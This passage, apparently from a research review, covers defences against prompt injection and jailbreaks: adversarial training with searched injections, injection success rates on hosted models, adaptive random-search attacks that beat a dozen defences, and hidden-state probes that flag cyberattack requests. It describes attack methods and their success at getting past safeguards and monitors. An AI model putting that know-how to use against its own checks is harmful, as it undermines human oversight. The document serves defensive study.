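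*SecPO* (2026) applies this approach to prompt injection. At each step, a language model proposes several injections for every training example, a judge scores how well each works on the current model, and training uses the best one. Training an eight-billion-parameter model this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs. *SecPO* also releases the injections as a fixed dataset and reports that training other models on it still improves security considerably. This would give developers who can only afford augmentation some of the benefit of a search, but the fixed dataset cannot adapt to weaknesses that remain in the new model.

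### Hosted models

Companies that host their own models can combine refusal training with filters and account bans, so a low attack success rate does not show which of these worked. Protection that works well in one setting can also fail in another, even without an adaptive attacker. When Chen and colleagues tested hosted models with fixed injections, OpenAI's GPT-5 followed only 0.2% of them on AgentDojo but 52.6% on SEP, a set of text tasks without tools. Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed 2.3% on AgentDojo and 74.6% on SEP.

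Adaptive attacks did much better than fixed ones on AgentDojo. Without any of the 12 defences, the random search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in every scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a median of 13 queries. On GPT-5 Mini, which had resisted every fixed attack, it succeeded in 75% of scenarios, with a median of 58 queries. These are 2025 models, and the test covers prompt injection rather than jailbreaks.

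Franco's jailbreak tests on Anthropic's 2026 models had lower success rates, but they did not separate the effect of training from that of other safeguards. A more specialised attacker might also have succeeded more often.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current methods for training models to reject harmful requests are not robust enough, and cite the attacks on the 12 defences as evidence. As a separate protection, they developed probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has deployed such probes in Gemini.

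The best probes were about as accurate as a separate language model reading the same requests, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Passing the most uncertain 8% of requests to a language model lowered the error rate further. But the probes did not greatly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and Kramár and colleagues think this may be impossible.
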